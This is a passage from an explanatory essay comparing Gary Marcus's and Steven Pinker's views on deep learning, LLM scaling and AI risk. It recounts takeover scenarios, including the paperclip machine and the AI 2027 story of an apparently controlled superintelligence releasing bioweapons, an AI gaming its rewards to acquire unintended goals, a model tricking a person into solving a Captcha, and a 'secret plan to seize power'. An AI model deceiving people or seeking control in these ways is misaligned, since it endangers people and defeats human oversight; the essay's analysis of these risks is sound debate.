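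One concern was how much data the networks needed. If someone says that a *schmister* is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, a listener immediately knows whether they have one, while a network of that time needed thousands of examples or more. Another concern was that networks that seemed to understand a task often failed after small changes to it. DeepMind's program for the video game Breakout seemed to have learned to tunnel through a wall, but researchers at Vicarious found that a later version failed when they changed the height of the paddle. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models dropped from 75 to 36 percent. Marcus connected such failures to *membled*, the strange past tense of *mail* that Pinker and Prince had discussed in 1988.

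Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and recommended combining it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules and facts. Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic. In his 2020 paper, he illustrated the advantage of symbolic programs with one that computes $y = x + 2$, which works even for numbers it has never been given. But symbolic programs don't learn on their own the way neural networks do. His examples of hybrids included Google Search and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In AlphaGo, networks judge positions while a conventional search procedure explores possible moves.

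*Symbols and grounding in large language models* confirms that networks had often failed at logic and at recombining familiar parts, where symbolic models do well. It also cautions that people's own inferences depend on what a sentence is about, in ways a purely formal rule would not predict.

Marcus's list of hybrids begins with his 1992 work with Pinker on the past tense, which he presents as a precedent. That work probably shaped his later ideas about engineering, since he held the hybrid view long before he worked in AI, but this is an inference. The verb theory and his proposals for AI divide the work differently. In the verb theory, memory holds the exceptions and blocks the rule. In his proposals for AI, networks mostly handle perception and learning from data, symbols handle reasoning, and nothing corresponds to blocking.

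Other parts of Marcus's critique came from elsewhere. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands *John loves Mary* can also understand *Mary loves John*, and that networks did not guarantee this. Marcus cites them on sentence structure and took from them the term "implementational connectionism", for networks that carry out symbolic operations. His concern with common sense comes largely from work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The two asked, for example, whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Answering takes knowledge of the world that choosing verb endings does not require. Marcus also drew on work at his company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought. It found that networks trained to play a slalom game had the same trouble with small changes as those trained on Breakout.

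### The 2022 dispute over GPT-3

Marcus found new errors to cite in LLMs. He told GPT-2, a model from 2019, that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and it put the total at seventeen. In his 2020 paper he predicted that systems without structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Others argued that scaling would remove such errors. Scaling means giving a model more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers that include the strengths of its links.

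In June 2022 Marcus argued about this with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander had predicted that later, larger models would overcome such problems. Pinker joined in with an essay included in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022). Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the last. He cited Marcus and Davis's argument that enormous training sets can at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world.

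In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus gave a 90 percent probability that AI needed a fundamentally new approach, compared with Alexander's 60 percent. He gave an 80 percent probability that symbols would be part of it, compared with Alexander's 34 percent, and less than 20 percent that scaling existing kinds of network alone would produce human-level general AI. Aaronson noticed that the disagreement was narrower than its tone suggested. Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films, read whole novels and answer subtle questions about the characters.

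GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and GPT-5 solved harder ones. Alexander was right about the blunders, and Pinker's doubt was misplaced. Marcus had been more guarded, allowing that LLMs could still improve somewhat and calling their failures evidence for trying other approaches, not proof that scaling would fail. But he had also treated such errors as signs that LLMs lacked an explicit world model, and the errors went away without anyone adding the kind he had in mind.

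Pinker's essay separated the question of whether larger networks will make better AI from the question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, which the dispute tended to merge. On the second question, Pinker noted that children speak quite well after three years, while GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of text, which would take roughly 10,000 years to say aloud without a break. Better answers about trophies do not reduce that difference. The verb studies also addressed the second question, so the success of later models does not refute them.

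Pinker has mostly underestimated what AI would do. He admitted in 2022 that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions. He also wrote that nobody was using it to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except as a demonstration, but LLMs soon became common for all three. In 2023, according to Alexander, he pointed out that a chatbot could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Alexander's letter is openly hostile, and he goes too far in suggesting that Pinker expected no further progress, since Pinker predicted "better and better gadgets" in the 2022 essay.

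Marcus's record of predictions is more mixed. He told the World Science Festival that he had wrongly expected IBM's Watson to lose at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and had not foreseen how popular ChatGPT would become. He correctly expected ChatGPT to make things up and spread misinformation.

### What the machines can do in 2026

In his 2022 reply to Pinker, Aaronson said that by the end of the decade people would know whether LLMs could produce original mathematical proofs. LLMs can now do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model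 solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

Marcus's view of LLMs has hardly changed. He told Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that an LLM approximates the function of how people use language, and that approximating a function is different from learning it. He also said that generative AI does not work for the kind of formal reasoning chess requires. In the World Science Festival interview, he said that networks still break down far from their training data. He credited most of the progress of the last couple of years to the "harness", the ordinary software around an LLM that lets it run programs and use other tools, and said that the harness is really symbolic AI.

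On one reading, scaling and better training have overtaken the critique. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so there was no proof to imitate. A defender of Marcus could say that the new proof recombines known techniques and is therefore a kind of interpolation. But if interpolation can produce some of the hardest reasoning in mathematics, being limited to it is much less restrictive than it seemed in 1998.

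On the other reading, the combination deserves the credit. Lean is a symbolic system in Marcus's sense, because its rules apply to any formula, familiar or not, and it catches errors that an LLM working alone might miss. Marcus had also already said in 2022 that using an LLM as only one component of a larger system, with a memory for symbolic statements, would count as the new approach he was calling for. Today's agents, with their tools and stored files, come close to that description.

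That defence weakens his original claim, which was about what happens inside a network or a mind. Lean is outside the LLM. It can reject an invalid step, but it does not choose the line of argument, and Claude still had to write millions of lines that passed the check. Human mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason without it. If any LLM that can run a program counts as neurosymbolic, almost every leading system qualifies and hardly any result could count against the theory. Pinker and Prince made a similar complaint about connectionists in 1988, warning against widening a class of models until it could explain anything. Marcus could fairly answer that the need for a checker shows how unreliable the network is, but saying that networks need checking is a weaker claim than saying they cannot extrapolate.

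Some of the progress also comes from the networks themselves. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Measuring it involves no tools or harness, so the software around the LLM cannot explain the improvement. But the improvement does not show how much of the success on hard problems comes from better networks and how much from the tools.

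Marcus's preferred test of AI is still whether it can understand a film. He told Hoffmann that he would be impressed by an AI that could follow a new film as reliably as an ordinary viewer and explain why a line is funny or a scene ironic. His 2022 promise to admit error is harder to test because it covers only a larger GPT-3 with nothing added, and developers have since changed how they train their models and what they connect them to.

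## Where Pinker and Marcus agree and differ on AI risk

Pinker and Marcus both doubt that today's AI thinks the way people do, and both reject forecasts that it will soon exterminate humanity. Pinker writes mainly against those forecasts, while Marcus regards the unreliable systems already in use as dangerous and has pressed governments since 2023 to regulate them.

### Pinker's case against a machine takeover

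Pinker set out his doubts about AI risk in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 defence of reason and progress. One of his main points was that intelligence helps a system reach a goal but does not supply the goal, so a system can be very good at solving problems without wanting power. People have both intelligence and a desire for power because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers do not have to build both into an AI.

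In the book, Pinker also criticized a scenario in which the machine has no wish for power. Someone tells a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to make paperclips, and it uses up everything within reach, including human bodies. Pinker objected that the story needs engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He also objected that a machine clever enough to rearrange matter would have to be too stupid to grasp what people meant. This second objection is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that intelligence doesn't supply goals, because a machine could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue the goal it has. His objection about the engineers is stronger, but it depends on how careful AI companies are, which no one can determine from a theory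 of intelligence.

In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the philosopher Émile Torres accuses Pinker of attacking straw men and taking at least two quotations completely out of context.

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs, and replied in writing with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). In it he stood by his view that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous, giving the paperclip machine as his first example. ("Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well wipe out humanity.) The letter's subheading reads "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

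In the first of the letter's four arguments, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Pinker had made the same case to Scott Aaronson in 2022, defining intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a rule change can also make a smart strategy stupid. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. Calling a machine "smarter than humans in every way" therefore explains nothing until someone defines "smarter".

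### Alexander's reply and Pinker's answer

Alexander replied in October that his argument relies only on the everyday meaning of "intelligence". In his view, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just short of the human level.

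Alexander also argues that intelligence behaves like a quantity in practice. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize as a general factor called *g*. He cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Likewise, the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

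This weakens one part of Pinker's position. In 2022 he expected AI to produce better and better gadgets, and a gadget improves at the job its makers had in mind. A single model that gets better at translation, poetry and forecasting at once is hard to describe as a gadget.

Other parts of Pinker's argument hold up. He had already written in 2022 that *g* is a real measurement but not a mechanism, much as horsepower is a useful figure that does not explain how a car moves. His point that reasoning alone cannot supply all knowledge also stands. Recent AI successes in mathematics needed no experiments because anyone can check a proof by reasoning, whereas finding out whether a drug works means giving it to patients and waiting. But a machine could take control from people without knowing everything, if its advantage over them were large enough. Pinker's argument is therefore much weaker against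 a machine that is far more capable than its makers than against one that is all-knowing.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about AI's motives and how far it would depend on people. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) summarizes both sides in a satire written in Rand's voice. On Robbins's account, Alexander holds that an AI can end up with goals its builders never intended, because it generalizes wrongly from its training or finds shortcuts to its rewards. This directly answers *Enlightenment Now*, since an AI could then seek power without being designed to. Pinker replies that AI relies on chips and electricity that people produce, which he counts as insurance. Alexander expects people to hand over power to the machines. Pinker's insurance helps only while people could still switch the machines off and would be willing to, and their willingness is hard to predict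 once a hospital or an army depends on the machines.

On 23 November Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In the forecast's darker ending, a superintelligent AI seems to be safely under control and brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, which the forecast named as the most likely year, was then about six weeks away. The remark about 2027 is a little unfair, because the killing happens in 2030 in the passage he quotes, and he grants that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027.

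Pinker's complaint about the odds is more serious. Robbins quotes him as calling them "moods with decimal points". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it doesn't supply the kind of basis Pinker asks for, because the researchers were also guessing without past cases to count.

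Without a basis for calculating the risk, Pinker can't establish that it is negligible either. Calling a scenario preposterous is also a probability estimate, just a very low one. He can fairly reply that the burden of proof lies with those who predict something unprecedented. How much evidence they need depends on what is at stake, which in this case is everyone's lives.

### Marcus on danger without superintelligence

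Marcus instead asked how much harm a weak AI could do. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), he distinguished the risk from AI in general from the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. His immediate worry was what he called "mediocre AI", not superintelligent machines beyond human control. Mediocre AI is unreliable but has huge numbers of users and access to other software and to people.

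Marcus argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes from access. One idiot with the nuclear codes, for example, could destroy the world. AI's access was growing quickly. The company Adept had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate practically any software, and OpenAI had reported that a model tricked a person into solving a Captcha, a test websites use to keep out bots. Marcus thought terrorists with such tools might trigger a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. Even if that didn't kill everyone, it could kill a great many people and badly disrupt civilization. He said nobody had any idea how likely any of this was. He had mentioned 1 percent on social media only as a thought experiment, but he added that the true figure was "not 0%".

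The same week, Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, calling for a pause in AI development. In April, his TED talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023) proposed a global nonprofit organization to regulate AI. In an interview with Calcalist (2023), he listed everyday harms he considered likely: people would take the wrong medicine because of false advice, criminals would use faked recordings to extort money from families, and bots would write code full of security holes. In May, he testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and argued for a national or international agency responsible for AI.

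Later that month, scientists and business leaders, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Marcus did not sign. "Extinction? I don't know," he told the AFP reporter Julie Jammot (2023) in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. He was not personally that concerned about it, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He took other disasters more seriously. Someone might use AI to manipulate the markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict might escalate to nuclear war.

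In 2024 Marcus published *Taming Silicon Valley*, a book about how to make AI serve the public. Late that year the journalist Casey Newton associated him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he always says AGI will come, just not soon. He would bet heavily that LLMs were reaching diminishing returns, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong was reason enough to prepare at once, because global treaties tend to take a decade.

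In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned that the human species might not survive the next five years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 percent. Marcus (2026) rejected the forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote that machines were not trying to take over and would not be anytime soon, and that superintelligence did not yet exist, though it presumably would eventually. He argued that even a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would need a way to do it, and said he had never seen a convincing account of how it could. He thought the best attempt was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He found it valuable as a call to take AI risk seriously but weak on how the extinction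 would happen.

Marcus still defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of how people at the two companies think. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing about the timing but calling that account disconcerting and plausible.

His language about extinction has become harsher since 2023, when he allowed that some of Yudkowsky's long-term scenarios were not inconceivable. The 2026 essay's subheading includes the phrase "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". But his view of the near term has changed little. In both 2023 and 2026, he thought mass death was possible but extinction within a few years was very unlikely. He has not claimed that extinction is impossible in the long run.

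Marcus also charges that a decade of warnings about AI doom has made AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI could kill everyone. Alexander argues in his October essay that the warnings are not a corporate plot, since company leaders gave them before they had companies and independent experts share them. That defends the motives behind the warnings but doesn't answer Marcus's charge about their effects, because a sincere warning can still attract investors. Marcus offers no evidence on how much of the money the warnings brought in, however, and companies whose products have over a billion users would have attracted a great deal of investment anyway.

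In the following weeks, Marcus turned to what governments should do. On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump, he gave the interview that PBS News published as *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later, Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported Marcus's warning that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient.

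### How unreliability can reassure and alarm

Pinker and Marcus do not appear to have debated AI risk with each other in public. They came closest in the 2022 dispute over GPT-3, when they took the same side and stressed the model's blunders. Marcus still says nobody can guarantee that a system will be honest or harmless.

Such unreliability can support opposite conclusions. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an AI performs each step of a task correctly with probability $p$, and that its mistakes are independent. Then:

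$$P(\text{no mistake in } n \text{ steps}) = p^n$$

With $p$ at 0.99 and 500 steps, the AI has a 99.3 percent chance of making at least one mistake. If the steps form a secret plan to seize power, and one mistake exposes it, the plan will almost certainly fail. If they are 500 separate decisions about patients' medicines, at least one patient will almost certainly get the wrong medicine. Errors that would stop a takeover can still cause accidents, which is why Marcus rejects the assumption that a stupid AI cannot be dangerous. A person who wants to deceive others does not even need an accurate AI, because false propaganda can work as well as true propaganda.

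The reassuring half of the argument is easier to undermine. If $p$ rises to 0.9999, the chance of completing all 500 steps rises to about 95 percent, and an AI that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better still. Alexander's evidence that models keep improving therefore weakens any reassurance based on their mistakes. It does not weaken Pinker's argument about motives, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable machine. Greater reliability would reduce the accidents that worry Marcus, but he would still have reason to fear criminals with better tools, and people may trust a more reliable system with more important decisions.

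### Superintelligence and regulation

Pinker and Marcus's clearest theoretical disagreement is about superintelligence. Pinker thinks the idea rests on a confused notion of intelligence. Marcus thinks engineers will probably build it once they have new methods, which is why he wrote in 2023 that LLMs are a dress rehearsal for technology that may be harder to control. Both views are compatible with the belief that the mind has several specialized parts. One can conclude, with Pinker, that no single scale measures all those parts, or expect engineers to build each part and then improve all of them.

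Pinker and Marcus agree more about extinction, which neither thinks is likely soon, and both distrust precise odds. But Marcus thinks we should prepare because the odds are unknown, while Pinker mainly concludes that we should distrust people who announce them. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) lists questions for a podcast interview with Pinker that month, including where the odds come from and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

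Marcus mostly stresses harms from what people do with AI or let it do. In 2023 he worried most about democracy, since cheap fake images and videos could help the best liars win elections. Later he added discrimination in jobs, insurance and housing, the use of error-prone AI to choose military targets, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and takes safety seriously, but his public argument with Alexander has been mostly about doom.

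Pinker and Marcus differ less on regulation than their tone suggests. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, and Pinker's proposed safeguards include liability and payment for harm. Those measures work through the courts after someone has been hurt, and they give companies a reason to be careful beforehand. They suit the errors and frauds on Marcus's list fairly well, at least where a victim can show which system caused the harm, but they suit a catastrophe badly because no company could pay for one. Marcus also wants an international treaty and a regulator with authority over the companies, and he wants work on both to begin well before anyone knows whether superintelligence is close.
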